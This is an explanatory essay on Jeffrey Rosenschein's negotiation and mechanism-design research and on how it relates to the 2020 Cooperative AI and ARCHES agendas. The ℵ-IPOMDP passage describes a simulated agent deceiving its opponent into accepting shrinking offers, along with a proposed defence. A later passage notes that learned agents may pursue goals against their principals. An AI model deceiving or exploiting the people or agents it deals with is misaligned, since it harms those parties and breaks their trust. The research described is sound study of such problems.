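# Jeffrey Rosenschein's negotiation research and its bearing on cooperative AI

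## Rosenschein's question: how can computers with different owners agree? (1982 to 1994)

Automated negotiation is the branch of computer science that studies programs that reach agreements with one another for people or organisations whose interests differ. In a simple case, a scheduling assistant settles a meeting time with somebody else's assistant. Researchers call such a program an agent, meaning that it chooses actions in pursuit of goals, usually for an owner, called its principal. Jeffrey S. Rosenschein, a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has worked on interacting agents since the early 1980s and did much to bring game theory into the subject. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In 2020, two research agendas, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* and *ARCHES*, took up related questions about cooperation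 among far more capable AI systems.

Rosenschein published his first paper on the subject in 1982, finished his doctorate at Stanford in 1986 and then moved to Jerusalem. His best-known work from this period is *Rules of Encounter* (Rosenschein and Zlotkin, 1994), a book written with his former doctoral student Gilad Zlotkin. It combines articles from the previous nine years into a theory of how to design the rules under which computers negotiate.

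### Deals between agents with different goals

In 1984 the study of several AI programs working together went by the name of distributed artificial intelligence, and most of it concerned teams. In a typical scheme one program announced a task, and any other program that could do it and was free took it on, with nothing expected in return. Programs passed partial results around on the same terms. This made sense as long as everyone involved wanted the same problem solved. Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985), in *Deals Among Rational Agents*, called it the "benevolent agent assumption" and objected that it severely restricted where the results could apply. An automated secretary arranging a meeting has to represent its owner's wishes to a secretary with a different owner. Autonomous vehicles from two NATO allies may meet in the field with different goals, and even enemy vehicles might both gain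 by avoiding combat for a while. (The money came from DARPA, the US military's research agency.)

These are mixed-motive situations, in which interests partly agree and partly conflict. The standard simple model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. Each cell of the table lists the row agent's utility (how good the outcome is for that agent), followed by the column agent's. The numbers are conventional, and only their order matters.

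| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row plays D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The row agent gets more by defecting whatever the column agent does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the column agent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the column agent defects. The same is true for the column agent. Mutual defection is therefore an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. It leaves each agent with 1, although each would have received 3 if both had cooperated.

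Rosenschein and Genesereth added offers. Each agent submits a move and a list of the complete outcomes it would accept. If an outcome appears on both lists, it becomes the deal, and both agents must carry out their parts. If several match, a fair arbiter picks one. If none match, each agent makes the move it submitted.

The proof that this leads to cooperation assumes that each agent treats the other's offers as rational and as fixed in advance. In each outcome below, the row agent's move comes first. The row agent can safely list DC, its favourite. It can leave out CD, which gives it 0, because defecting without a deal guarantees it at least 1. It can also leave out DD, because CC is better for both agents. A rational column agent will not list DC, its own worst outcome, so DC will go unmatched and the row agent can only gain by adding CC to its list. The same reasoning leads the column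 agent to list CD and CC, so CC is the only outcome on both lists.

The offer stage removes the risk that an agent will cooperate while the other defects, leaving it with 0. An agent that offers to cooperate is committed only if the other agent is also committed, and until then its submitted move is still D. But this works only if agreements are enforced. Without enforcement, the agents face the original payoffs again as soon as they have agreed, and either can get 5 by breaking the deal while the other keeps it. Rosenschein and Genesereth assumed that promises are binding and did not explain what would make them so.

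Binding promises also do not settle which deal to make. In the game of chicken, two agents can take 3 each, or one can get 5 and the other 2. If the row agent expects the column agent to accept anything from 2 upwards, it does best to offer only the outcome that gives it 5. But if the column agent reasons the same way, their offers do not overlap and both lose. Rosenschein and Genesereth tried some repairs. One was to let agents offer a package of two lopsided outcomes and have chance decide between them. Another was to have each agent assume that the other bargains exactly as hard as it does. That requires a common scale for the two agents' utilities, which, as Rosenschein and Genesereth admitted, utility theory does not ordinarily provide.

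Genesereth, Ginsberg and Rosenschein (1986), in *Cooperation Without Communication*, dealt with agents that cannot exchange offers at all. This work was published after the paper on deals but came first, circulating as a Stanford report in 1984, and the paper on deals generalises it. *Cooperation Without Communication* extended the idea of rationality from single actions to decision procedures. For example, if two copies of one program play a symmetric game, they will make the same move, so DC and CD cannot occur, and a procedure that leads to CC is better than one that leads to DD. The agents don't need to promise anything, but each must be able to rely on how the other decides, which requires knowing a lot about a program that belongs to someone else.

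Such knowledge is not enough in some games, such as those where two joint plans are equally good and the agents only have to settle on the same one. Rosenschein and Genesereth noted that their earlier methods failed in this case and that very little communication would fix the problem. The agents could identify themselves and follow a common rule, such as giving the first action to the agent whose name comes first. By making full offers, the agents could handle both this case and the prisoner's dilemma in one framework.

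### Agreeing on the rules before writing the programs

With Zlotkin, Rosenschein shifted his focus from the agents to the rules they negotiate under. Economists call this mechanism design, which means choosing the rules of an interaction so that self-interested behaviour leads to a desired result. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, a 1996 journal article by Zlotkin and Rosenschein, contrasts this approach with the usual practice of asking how to program a computer for a given interaction.

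They claimed no new game theory and acknowledged that others had used it in computer science before them. In *Early Research in Multiagent Systems at Hebrew University*, Rosenschein claims priority only within artificial intelligence. He says the 1985 paper was the first in that field to use game theory to analyse interacting agents, and that his work with Zlotkin from 1989 was the first to use mechanism design.

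Zlotkin and Rosenschein argued that computers fit game theory unusually well. Game theorists imagine a player who adopts a complete rule of behaviour before the game begins and then follows it without exception. A computer whose owner programmed it in advance fits that description fairly well, while most people do not.

Rosenschein and Zlotkin pictured the process as a meeting of a standards committee, where engineers from IBM, Apple, Toshiba and Sony decide how their companies' handheld assistants will schedule appointments with one another. The engineers have to agree on a protocol, the public rules that determine which offers an assistant may make, in what order, and what counts as agreement. Each company then gives its own assistant a strategy, its private way of choosing moves within the protocol. In chess, the protocol would be the rules of the game and the strategy would be a player's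 way of choosing moves. No company can dictate another's strategy, but together they can look for a protocol under which even a selfish programmer would choose a strategy that suits the others.

The engineers will want different things from the protocol. One wants fast agreements, even if they are not the best available. IBM's engineer wants protection against manipulative agents, and another wants the highest average utility. Rosenschein and Zlotkin offered to work out what each protocol would achieve and left the choice to the companies. That is a sensible division of labour, but the committee members have conflicting interests and must themselves negotiate, and the theory gives them no protocol for doing so.

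### Five standards for judging the rules

Zlotkin and Rosenschein listed five attributes that such a committee might look for: efficiency, stability, simplicity, distribution and symmetry. An imaginary telephone market illustrates all five. In the early 1990s, telephone customers in the United States chose a default long-distance company. Suppose instead that whenever someone dials, a chip in the telephone requests a price from every company's computer and gives the call to the lowest bidder. MCI can carry the call at an acceptable profit for 18 cents a minute, AT&T for 20 and Sprint for 23.

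This arrangement already has distribution, which means that the rules need no central decision maker. Each telephone holds its own small auction, so there is no central point that could slow the whole system down or stop it by failing. The arrangement also has symmetry, which means that no agent plays a special role, so the carriers don't need to decide who does what before they start.

If the telephone pays the winner its own bid, MCI has a reason to ask for more than 18 cents. Its computer might bid 21 if it predicts that nobody else will go below 22. The protocol then lacks stability, which requires that no designer can gain by switching from the agreed strategy, here honest bidding, to a manipulative one. It also lacks simplicity, which requires little computation and communication, because the carriers will pay programmers to model their rivals' bidding and find out whose switching stations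 are down. And if AT&T bids 20, MCI loses a call that it could have carried more cheaply, so the protocol is also inefficient.

An efficient agreement does not waste utility. Zlotkin and Rosenschein mainly tested for efficiency using Pareto optimality, which means that no agent could do better under a different agreement without another doing worse. They treated the sum of everyone's gains as a secondary test, since a self-interested agent has no reason to take less to raise the total.

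One change to the protocol deals with all three failures. The lowest bidder still wins, but the telephone pays it the second-lowest bid. If MCI bids 18 cents, it now receives 20. Bidding higher could lose MCI the call but could never raise its payment, because AT&T's bid sets that. Bidding lower wouldn't raise the payment either, and MCI might have to carry the call at a loss. If it bid 1 cent and a rival bid 10, for example, it would have to carry the call for 10. The rule is therefore incentive compatible, meaning that no agent gains by misreporting its private information, here its cost. Economists call it Vickrey's mechanism.

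The customer pays for this, at 20 cents a minute instead of 18, though the difference shrinks as more carriers join. The argument also holds only if the carriers do not collude. If AT&T agreed to bid 22, MCI would collect 22 cents and the two could split the extra.

Stability matters most in open systems, where unfamiliar agents keep arriving with new goals and strategies. If following the rules is in each newcomer's own interest, the rules will hold without enforcement even as agents come and go. A committee cannot always get stability along with every other property on the list. In a later comparison of two negotiation mechanisms, Zlotkin and Rosenschein found the stricter one more stable and the more tolerant one more efficient.

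### Later recognition and statements

The 1985 paper won the Influential Paper Award of the International Foundation for Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems in 2007, and *Rules of Encounter* won it in 2026. The 2026 committee called the book "a foundational work" for bringing game theory and mechanism design to the study of agents that each pursue their own interests, according to Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Prestigious IFAAMAS Influential Paper Award to Professor Jeffrey S. Rosenschein*.

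Rosenschein looked back over 43 years of research in a keynote at the foundation's conference in Detroit in May 2025. The published abstract, *Multiagent Systems, and the Search for Appropriate Foundations* (2025), lists "AI systems' historical over-emphasis on (narrowly defined) performance" among the topics. This is a criticism of the field's priorities, but the abstract gives no argument for it and does not connect it to AI risk.

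*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024), which Rosenschein wrote with five others, mentions AI safety by name. It studies an agent facing an opponent that can model it more deeply than it can model the opponent. In the simulations, a sender proposes how to split one unit of money in each of twelve rounds, and if the receiver rejects the split, both get nothing. The sender with the deeper model opens with a fairly generous offer, which leads the receiver to conclude that the sender makes offers at random. Rejecting a random sender's offer cannot improve the next one, so the receiver's best policy under that belief is to accept every offer. The sender then cuts its offers sharply.

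With the proposed defence, the receiver does not need to understand the trick. It checks whether the pattern of offers and its own total earnings look like what a truly random sender would produce. If they do not, it refuses every later offer, even though it loses earnings by doing so. In 1985 Rosenschein and Genesereth could assume that an outside power held both agents to their deal. Here the sender is restrained only because it can foresee the refusal. Alon and colleagues found that this threat narrowed the gap in earnings, and they suggested that the method could help prevent AI agents from deceiving people or each other. With strict settings, however, the receiver also cut off senders that really were random, and the greedier of the two deceptive senders would not deal with it at all unless the settings were loose.

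## How the negotiation rules work, and when lying pays (1989 to 1996)

A protocol can suit one kind of job and fail in another, so the engineers on a standards committee first have to say what their agents will negotiate about. Rosenschein and Zlotkin started with an easy case, like that of two neighbours who each drive their children to school. If some of the children attend the same school, sharing the driving would save trips. If the neighbours can't agree on a plan, each drives alone as before and is no worse off. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) call this a task-oriented domain in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, and work out which deals agents will reach there and when an agent can gain by lying about its tasks.

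### Trading tasks

A task-oriented domain consists of a set of possible tasks, a list of agents and a cost function. For any set of tasks X, c(X) is the cost of one agent doing everything in X, and it is the same for every agent. The cost of doing no tasks is zero, and adding tasks to a set never lowers its cost. In the standard example, two postmen each start with a sack of letters, visit the houses on the envelopes and return to the post office. A postman can carry any number of letters, so the cost depends only on the distance travelled. In another example, two agents search a shared database, and one can save the other a step by passing on a list that both need.

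Suppose agent 1 begins with the task set T1 and agent 2 with T2. A deal gives them new sets, D1 and D2, which together cover all the original tasks. Agent 1's utility is the cost it saves, c(T1) − c(D1), and agent 2's is c(T2) − c(D2). If they fail to agree, each does its own original tasks, so the conflict outcome gives both a utility of zero.

Neither agent will accept a deal worth less than zero to it, and an efficient deal must also be Pareto optimal. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call the deals that meet both conditions the negotiation set, and they proved that it always contains at least one deal. Often it contains several, and then the agents will disagree about which to choose.

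### Who should concede?

The monotonic concession protocol gives the agents a way to settle on one deal:

1. Both agents propose a deal at the same time.
2. If one agent's proposal gives the other at least what the other asked for, that proposal becomes the deal. If both proposals do so, a coin toss decides between them.
3. Otherwise there is another round, in which each agent either repeats its proposal or concedes by demanding less. No agent may raise its demand.
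4. If neither agent concedes, the negotiation ends in the conflict outcome.

These rules leave open who should concede and by how much. For that, Rosenschein and Zlotkin turned to the economist Frederik Zeuthen, who had measured how willing each bargainer is to risk a breakdown:

risk = (utility of own offer − utility of the other's offer) / utility of own offer

Each agent's risk depends only on its own utilities. If the other agent's offer is barely better for it than no deal, its risk is close to 1 and it has little to lose by holding out. If the other's offer is almost as good for it as its own, its risk is close to 0. The agent with the lower risk has more to lose from a breakdown, so it concedes just enough that the other must concede next.

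For example, suppose two agents can save 8 units between them. Agent 1 proposes 6 for itself and 2 for agent 2, while agent 2 proposes 5 for itself and 3 for agent 1. Agent 1's risk is (6 − 3)/6, or 0.5, and agent 2's is (5 − 2)/5, or 0.6, so agent 1 concedes. If it lowers its demand to 4.9, its risk becomes about 0.39 and agent 2's falls to 0.38, so agent 2 concedes next. They continue this way, closing in on 4 each.

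They end up there because of a simple relation between risk and the product of the two utilities. Write u1(A) for agent 1's utility from its own offer A and u1(B) for its utility from agent 2's offer B, and likewise for agent 2. Agent 1 has the lower risk when

1 − u1(B)/u1(A) < 1 − u2(A)/u2(B),

which rearranges to

u1(A) × u2(A) < u1(B) × u2(B).

So the agent whose offer has the smaller product always concedes. In the example, agent 1's first offer has a product of 12 and agent 2's has 15, so agent 1 concedes first. Each new offer has a larger product than the other agent's current offer, until the agents reach the deal with the largest product. This deal is the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. The economist John Harsanyi had already shown that Zeuthen's rule leads to it.

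Nash had derived the solution from five conditions for a fair bargain. Nobody should do worse than without a deal, the deal should be Pareto optimal, and a symmetric situation should have a symmetric result. It should not matter whether an agent counts its gains in dollars or cents. Removing options the agents would not have chosen should not change their choice. Zlotkin and Rosenschein relied on only the first four conditions. They adopted Nash's solution as a reasonable outcome without arguing that it is the only fair one.

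Zeuthen's rule has a weakness at the end of a negotiation. Suppose only two deals remain, one worth 5 to agent 1 and 3 to agent 2, and the other worth 3 and 5. Each agent proposes the deal it prefers. Their risks are equal, so under the rule both should concede. But an agent that expects the other to concede does better by standing still and taking 5. If both stand still, both get nothing, which makes this another game of chicken. One fix is to toss a coin to decide which agent must concede. The loser then does best to concede, because it expects the winner to stand still. Zlotkin and Rosenschein report that, for each kind of deal they studied, the concession protocol has an equilibrium strategy based on Zeuthen's measure.

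Their later results do not depend on how the agents reach the deal with the largest product. Agents that know each other's tasks could calculate that deal without bargaining. If their tasks are private, they first have to announce them, and an agent might misreport its own.

### The postman who hides a letter

Suppose house B is 1 km north of the post office and house F is 4 km south. Postman 1 has letters for both houses and postman 2 has a letter for F only. Working alone, postman 1 would walk 10 km and postman 2 would walk 8 km. If both are honest, they can divide the work in these ways, apart from wasteful divisions that send both to the same house:

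| Postman 1 visits | Postman 2 visits | Postman 1 saves | Postman 2 saves | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | F | 8 km | 0 km | 0 |
| F | B | 2 km | 6 km | 12 |
| B and F | neither | 0 km | 8 km | 0 |
| neither | B and F | 10 km | −2 km | unacceptable to postman 2 |

The protocol selects the deal with a product of 12, so postman 1 makes the long trip and saves only 2 km.

Suppose that postman 1 hides the letter for B. Each postman then appears to have one letter for F, and one of them can take both. Whoever goes appears to save nothing, and the other appears to save 8 km. The two deals tie, so a coin toss decides. If postman 1 loses, it walks to F and secretly delivers the letter to B as well, for a true saving of zero. If it wins, it walks only the 2 km to B and back, and saves 8 km. Its average saving is 4 km, twice what it would have saved by being honest. Postman 2's average saving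 falls from 6 km to 4 km.

The lie works because there are only a few ways to divide two houses, and a false announcement can change which one the agents choose. Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore considered an all-or-nothing deal, in which a weighted lottery decides who does all the work. If postman 1 does everything with probability p, its expected saving is 10 − 10p and postman 2's is 8 − 10(1 − p). The product of the two savings is largest when they are equal, at p = 0.6. Each postman then saves 4 km on average.

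If postman 1 hides the letter for B under this protocol, the postmen appear to have equal workloads, so the lottery becomes even. Half the time postman 1 walks 10 km to F and B, and half the time it walks 2 km to deliver the hidden letter. That averages 6 km, so it still saves 4 km, the same as if it had told the truth. The lie lowers its chance of having to do everything, but it still has to deliver the hidden letter when it wins the lottery.

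### Which lies can pay

Zlotkin and Rosenschein considered three kinds of lie. An agent can hide a task, invent a task it could not produce when asked (a phantom), or invent one it could produce (a decoy). A postman can turn a phantom letter into a decoy by writing a note and putting it in an envelope.

In one of their examples of a phantom, two postmen both have letters for a house 2 km away and for another 1 km away in a different direction. If both are honest, they toss a coin for the shorter trip and each saves 3 km on average. If postman 1 instead claims to have a third letter, for a house 3 km beyond the nearer one, postman 2 will never agree to go that far. Postman 1 therefore gets that side of town, walks to the nearer house and back, and saves 4 km. Nobody finds out that there was no third letter. In an all-or-nothing lottery, however, the extra letter makes postman 1 appear to start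 with more work, which raises his chance of having to do everything to three quarters and cuts his average saving to 1.5 km. There is also a one in four chance that postman 2 has to do everything and asks for the missing letter.

Whether a lie can pay also depends on how costs combine. Zlotkin and Rosenschein defined three classes of domain, each a special case of the one before:

- In a subadditive domain, doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately: c(X ∪ Y) ≤ c(X) + c(Y). The postmen's domain is subadditive because they have to return to the post office. Without that requirement, two houses 1 km away on opposite sides would cost 1 km each but 3 km together.
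- In a concave domain, new tasks never add more cost to a large set than they would to a smaller set contained in it. The database example is concave, and so is the postmen's domain if the roads form no loops.
- In a modular domain, the cost of two sets together is the sum of their costs minus the cost of the tasks they share: c(X ∪ Y) = c(X) + c(Y) − c(X ∩ Y). An example is sending faxes when each connection has a fixed price. The case of houses B and F is modular too, because each house has its own road from the post office.

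The table below gives their results for two agents. A fixed division assigns each agent its tasks outright. A general lottery splits the tasks into two bundles and draws lots for who takes which, and in an all-or-nothing lottery one of the bundles is empty. "Can pay" means the lie benefits the liar in at least some encounters.

| Domain | Kind of deal | Hidden task | Phantom task | Decoy task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
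| Subadditive | Fixed division | can pay | can pay | can pay |
| Subadditive | All-or-nothing lottery | never pays | a penalty deters it | can pay |
| Subadditive | General lottery | can pay | a penalty deters it | can pay |
| Concave | Fixed division | can pay | can pay | can pay |
| Concave | All-or-nothing lottery | never pays | never pays | never pays |
| Concave | General lottery | can pay | never pays | never pays |
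| Modular | Fixed division | can pay | never pays | never pays |
| Modular | All-or-nothing lottery | never pays | never pays | never pays |
| Modular | General lottery | can pay | never pays | never pays |

Giving the agents more deals to choose from can make lying easier. In one example, two postmen each have letters for five houses, four of them the same. Each house is 1 km from the post office on its own road. Honest bargaining saves each postman 4 km on average. Suppose postman 1 hides a letter for one of the shared houses. A general lottery may put that house in a short route that postman 1 gets three times out of four, so postman 1 usually delivers the hidden letter without travelling any farther. Its average saving rises to 4.5 km. With an all-or-nothing lottery, the same lie would reduce its saving to about 3.8 km.

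Decoys can defeat even the all-or-nothing lottery if the roads form loops. Suppose postman 1 has a round of 6 km, postman 2 has one of 4 km, and a tour of all the houses is 7 km. If both are honest, each saves 1.5 km on average. Now suppose postman 1 invents a letter for a house that it would pass anyway. Its own round is still 6 km, but the full tour appears to be 9 km, and the lottery gives postman 1 a slightly smaller chance of having to walk it. If postman 1 loses the lottery, it skips the invented letter and walks only 7 km. The lie raises its average saving to 1.72 km and cuts postman 2's to 0.5 km. Postman 1 doesn't need to know where postman 2 is going. Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that an agent that knows only that it has the heavier workload can construct a decoy that may help it and will never hurt it.

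Even the entries marked "never pays" apply only when the other agent is honest too. The second-price telephone auction gives a stronger guarantee, because honest bidding is best there whatever the other bidders do.

In their 1993 lecture *Consenting Agents*, Rosenschein and Zlotkin used these results to answer a *Boston Globe* article about software that might lie for its owner, for example by inventing an appointment to force a meeting into a convenient slot. They said the article had missed that designers can sometimes choose rules under which no one gains by lying. Their answer holds if the designers can establish that their domain is concave, but Rosenschein and Zlotkin did not show that meeting scheduling is.

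### When goals clash

Postmen never get in each other's way, but in state-oriented domains an agent's actions can have side effects on others. Each agent wants the world to end up in one of a set of acceptable states. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in their other 1996 article, give the example of a couple with one car. On a weekday, whoever takes the car leaves the other without it. At the weekend, one wants to drive to a baseball game and the other wants to do carpentry in the garage, so driving away helps the carpenter without any agreement.

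Some goals are incompatible, as when one agent wants the orange block on top of the blue one and the other wants the blue block on top of the orange. Others are compatible but take a lot of work to achieve together. In one arrangement of blocks, each agent could reach its own goal with 2 units of work, but any plan that achieves both goals takes at least 8. If utility means work saved, no deal is possible, because at least one agent would do more work than it would alone.

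Zlotkin and Rosenschein's remedy was to give each goal a worth, the highest cost an agent would accept to achieve it, and to define utility as that worth minus the agent's actual cost. Suppose both goals are worth 10, the joint plan costs 8, and achieving either goal alone costs 2. If the agents split the joint work equally, each gains 6. If they toss a coin and only the winner pursues its goal, each gains 4 on average, so they prefer the joint plan. But if the goals are worth only 5, each agent gains 1 by splitting the work and 1.5 on average by tossing the coin, so both prefer the coin toss even though it leaves one goal unachieved.

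A semi-cooperative deal applies this idea to agents whose goals conflict. They work together to reach an agreed intermediate state, then use a lottery to choose whose goal to achieve. For example, two agents that want different towers built on the same spot could first clear the site together, which saves both of them work even though only one will get its tower.

Worth-oriented domains also give every state a value, so an agent can settle for part of what it wants. In the Tileworld, a standard test environment of the time, agents push tiles into holes whose values differ from agent to agent. An agent might give up one hole in return for help with another. Rosenschein and Zlotkin acknowledged that lying is harder to prevent in these broader domains. Other agents may know an agent's goal without knowing how much it values that goal. At a junction, for example, a car's lane shows where it is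 heading but not how urgent its journey is.

### What the theory assumes

Zlotkin and Rosenschein state six assumptions in the article on state-oriented domains:

- Designers build their agents to maximise expected utility. Such an agent prefers a 51% chance of $100 to a certain $50.
- Each negotiation is isolated. An agent cannot make commitments about future negotiations, and its past behaviour does not affect how others treat it.
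- The designers can convert different agents' utilities into common units.
- All agents can carry out the same operations, at the same cost.
- Agents keep their public commitments, and somebody can monitor and, if necessary, enforce them.
- Agents cannot pay one another. There is no money with which to compensate an agent for a bad deal.

The lotteries that discourage lying depend heavily on binding commitments. In the honest version of the case of B and F, there is a 40% chance that postman 2 has to do everything and walk 10 km, although it could have delivered its own letter by walking 8 km. The deal was good for it before the lottery, but once it has lost, it would rather back out of the deal. A cautious owner might also refuse to let an agent take this gamble, which is why the theory needs agents that care only about average outcomes.

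Because encounters are isolated, a liar has no reputation to lose, so the rules have to make honesty worthwhile within a single negotiation. The telephone auction uses money to give carriers a reason to be honest, but payments are banned here. Rosenschein had explored payments in separate work with Eithan Ephrati, using the Clarke tax, a voting procedure in which the agents' taxes have to leave the system. Zlotkin and Rosenschein counted this as waste that their own approach avoids.

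The theory also assumes that agents can calculate their costs. For a postman with many letters, finding the shortest round is the travelling salesman problem, for which nobody knows a fast exact method. Zlotkin and Rosenschein acknowledged that real programs lack the unlimited reasoning power that game theory often assumes, and they left the question of how to compute deals to later work.

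## What the two agendas of 2020 took up and what they added

Only one of the two agendas of 2020, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), cites *Rules of Encounter*. It does so in five places. Four of them cite the book in a list with other works, two in the review of earlier research and one each in passages on automated negotiation and bargaining. The fifth cites it alone, in support of the statement that researchers on multi-agent systems have long recommended mechanism design. Yoram Bachrach of the AI company DeepMind, one of the paper's eight authors, was a doctoral student of Rosenschein.

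Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, list nothing by Rosenschein or Zlotkin among their references.

Dafoe and colleagues knew the book, but none of the five passages that cite it uses any of its results, so the citations aren't evidence that the agenda rests on it. Rosenschein's ideas are relevant to ARCHES even though it doesn't cite them. Critch and Krueger want stakeholders to tell a shared AI system honestly where they disagree, and their model is a kind of auction in which honest bidders don't regret their bids. The second-price telephone auction is a simple example.

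### Four capabilities for cooperation

Dafoe and colleagues ask how AI research can help people and machines find ways to make each other better off. By 2020, many of the best-known successes of multi-agent machine learning were in games such as Go and two-player poker, where one side wins only what the other loses. Using a rough keyword count, Dafoe and colleagues found that about 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning papers were to work on such conflicts, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent research. Mixed-motive situations were already familiar in Rosenschein's field, and the agenda was largely an appeal to machine learning researchers to study them too.

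It groups the skills that agents need under four headings, each of which has some counterpart in the theory of 1994:

| Capability | What it covers | Counterpart in *Rules of Encounter* |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Predicting what others will do from their beliefs, preferences and abilities | Agents know each other's tasks, or announce them under rules that can make honesty pay |
| Communication | Building a shared language and coping with deception | Agents exchange offers with a fixed meaning |
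| Commitment | Making promises and threats credible | The theory assumes that deals are binding |
| Institutions | Norms, laws, markets and other rules that shape behaviour | The protocol that the designers agree on |

Communication can help players coordinate in a stag hunt but may achieve nothing in chicken. In a stag hunt, two hunters get 1 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who hunts stag alone loses 1.2, and anyone who hunts hare gets 0. Both may fully understand these payoffs and still hunt hare because each fears that the other will. If one says "stag", the other has a reason to hunt stag too, and the speaker then does best to follow through. In chicken, each driver wants the other to swerve, so a driver who hears "I'm going straight" may pretend not to have heard.

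The 1994 theory requires much less understanding and communication than this, because designers settle the meaning of every offer in advance. Dafoe and colleagues also consider situations where designers can't do that. A self-driving car may have to interpret a police officer's wave, or judge whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed the car.

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish two perspectives on such problems. A researcher taking the individual perspective improves one agent's ability to cooperate, while one taking the planner perspective changes rules or policies to improve the welfare of a whole population. Rosenschein and Zlotkin drew much the same distinction in 1994 between strategies and protocols. The standards committee fits both perspectives, because its engineers design rules for everyone while each represents one company. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote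 that an individual's goals might lead to the design of institutions, but neither they nor Rosenschein and Zlotkin say how such a committee should settle its own conflicts.

Dafoe and colleagues also distinguish vertical from horizontal coordination. Vertical coordination is between a person and the AI system that acts for that person, and the difficulty is aligning the system's goals with the person's. Horizontal coordination is between several principals whose interests all count. Dafoe and colleagues place cooperative AI on the horizontal side and take the agents' basic preferences as given. Zlotkin and Rosenschein made a similar assumption, that designers build agents to maximise expected utility. This was reasonable for a program whose owner had written its strategy, but it is harder to justify for systems that learn, because machine learning, as Dafoe and colleagues note, tends to find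 solutions that nobody expected or wanted. An agent that pursues something other than its principal's interests may accept a deal that serves its own goals but is bad for the principal.

### What makes a promise binding?

The largest change from the 1994 theory concerns commitment. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assumed that somebody could enforce a deal, while Dafoe and colleagues treat enforcement as a problem to solve. For example, a car may need to cross several lanes of heavy traffic. Another car would make room, but only if the first could commit to moving on instead of staying in the gap.

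In the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used earlier, suppose the row agent binds itself to cooperate whatever the column agent does. The column agent would get 5 by defecting or 3 by cooperating, so it defects. Now suppose the row agent binds itself to cooperate if and only if the column agent does. The column agent would get 3 by cooperating or 1 by defecting, so it cooperates.

Dafoe and colleagues call a promise of the first kind unconditional and one of the second kind conditional. Both are unilateral here, because the row agent can make them alone. A multilateral commitment, such as a legal contract, takes effect only when several parties consent.

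Unilateral, unconditional commitments are the easiest to make, since an agent only has to do something that is hard to undo. For example, when a large firm adopts a technical standard, other firms can plan around it. Conditional commitments are harder because the agent has to bind itself to a pattern of behaviour. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a compact in which each participating US state promises its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states promise the same. Together, these separate promises have the effect of a multilateral agreement.

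The offers that Rosenschein and Genesereth described in 1985 were also conditional, but they came without a commitment device, meaning anything that makes a promise or threat credible by removing options or penalising a breach. Dafoe and colleagues discuss four kinds:

- **Reputation.** An agent that breaks its word loses future partners. The 1994 theory excluded this by treating each negotiation as isolated.
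- **Delegation.** The agents hand the decision to a trusted third party.
- **Contracts.** A court enforces the agreement, or a "smart contract" does so automatically in software.
- **Hardware.** Tamper-proof equipment carries out a commitment or records a breach. After a crash, for instance, sensor recordings could provide evidence of what each car did.

Dafoe and colleagues suggest these as research directions and do not test any of them on AI agents. Some also depend on solving other problems. For example, a reputation is of little use if an agent can break a promise and come back under a new name.

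### Many owners and many systems

Critch and Krueger start from a different concern, how AI could lead to human extinction, and examine 29 research directions that might reduce the risk. They describe people as delegating tasks to AI systems, and classify the cases by the number of stakeholders and then the number of systems. A stakeholder can be a person or an institution that acts as a unit. Single/single delegation has one stakeholder and one system, single/multi has one stakeholder and several systems, multi/single has several stakeholders and one system, and multi/multi has several of each. Rosenschein's two postmen, who work for different owners, are already a small case of multi/multi delegation.

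Most earlier technical work on catastrophic risks from AI dealt with single/single delegation. Critch and Krueger doubt that the world would stay that simple, and they call their argument the multiplicity thesis. Once one stakeholder can delegate effectively to one powerful system, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rival research groups will want to build their own.

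The thesis leaves open whether people could manage the result, and Critch and Krueger give evidence on both sides. In 1987 governments signed a treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. In the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, however, the trading algorithms of competing owners together caused a sudden collapse. Without making a prediction, Critch and Krueger argue that researchers should work on technical solutions for multi/multi delegation before anyone urgently needs them. Even a modest chance of trouble supports that advice, but researchers would still have to work out which solutions to prepare.

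Direction 24, on resolving planning disagreements, comes close to Rosenschein's original question but uses one shared AI system in place of the negotiating agents. The system has to find a plan that several stakeholders with different values or beliefs will accept.

Differences in belief can make agreement easier. Suppose two owners share a computer tomorrow. One thinks there is an 80% chance of rain and the other thinks there is a 20% chance. If they divide the day equally, each gets half of it. If the first owner gets the whole day when it rains and the second gets it when it stays dry, each expects 80% of a day. Both prefer the second plan, although one will end up with nothing. This plan also depends on commitment, because the second owner will want to back out once it starts to rain. The postmen could not make such a bet because they agreed on all the costs and probabilities. Critch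 and Krueger cite work by Critch and Stuart Russell on the conditions a plan must meet to be Pareto optimal when stakeholders judge it by their own beliefs.

### Programs that read each other's code

Two programs can read each other's source code, a kind of access that people do not have to each other's thoughts. Direction 12 concerns the resulting behaviour, on which Critch and Krueger found very little research. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz had introduced its central idea, program equilibrium, in 2004. Each player submits a program, and the programs read each other before choosing a move. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

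Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, explains this with the prisoner's dilemma. If both players submit a program that cooperates when the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise, each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Because the code serves as a conditional commitment, cooperation is stable even though the agents meet only once and nobody enforces a deal.

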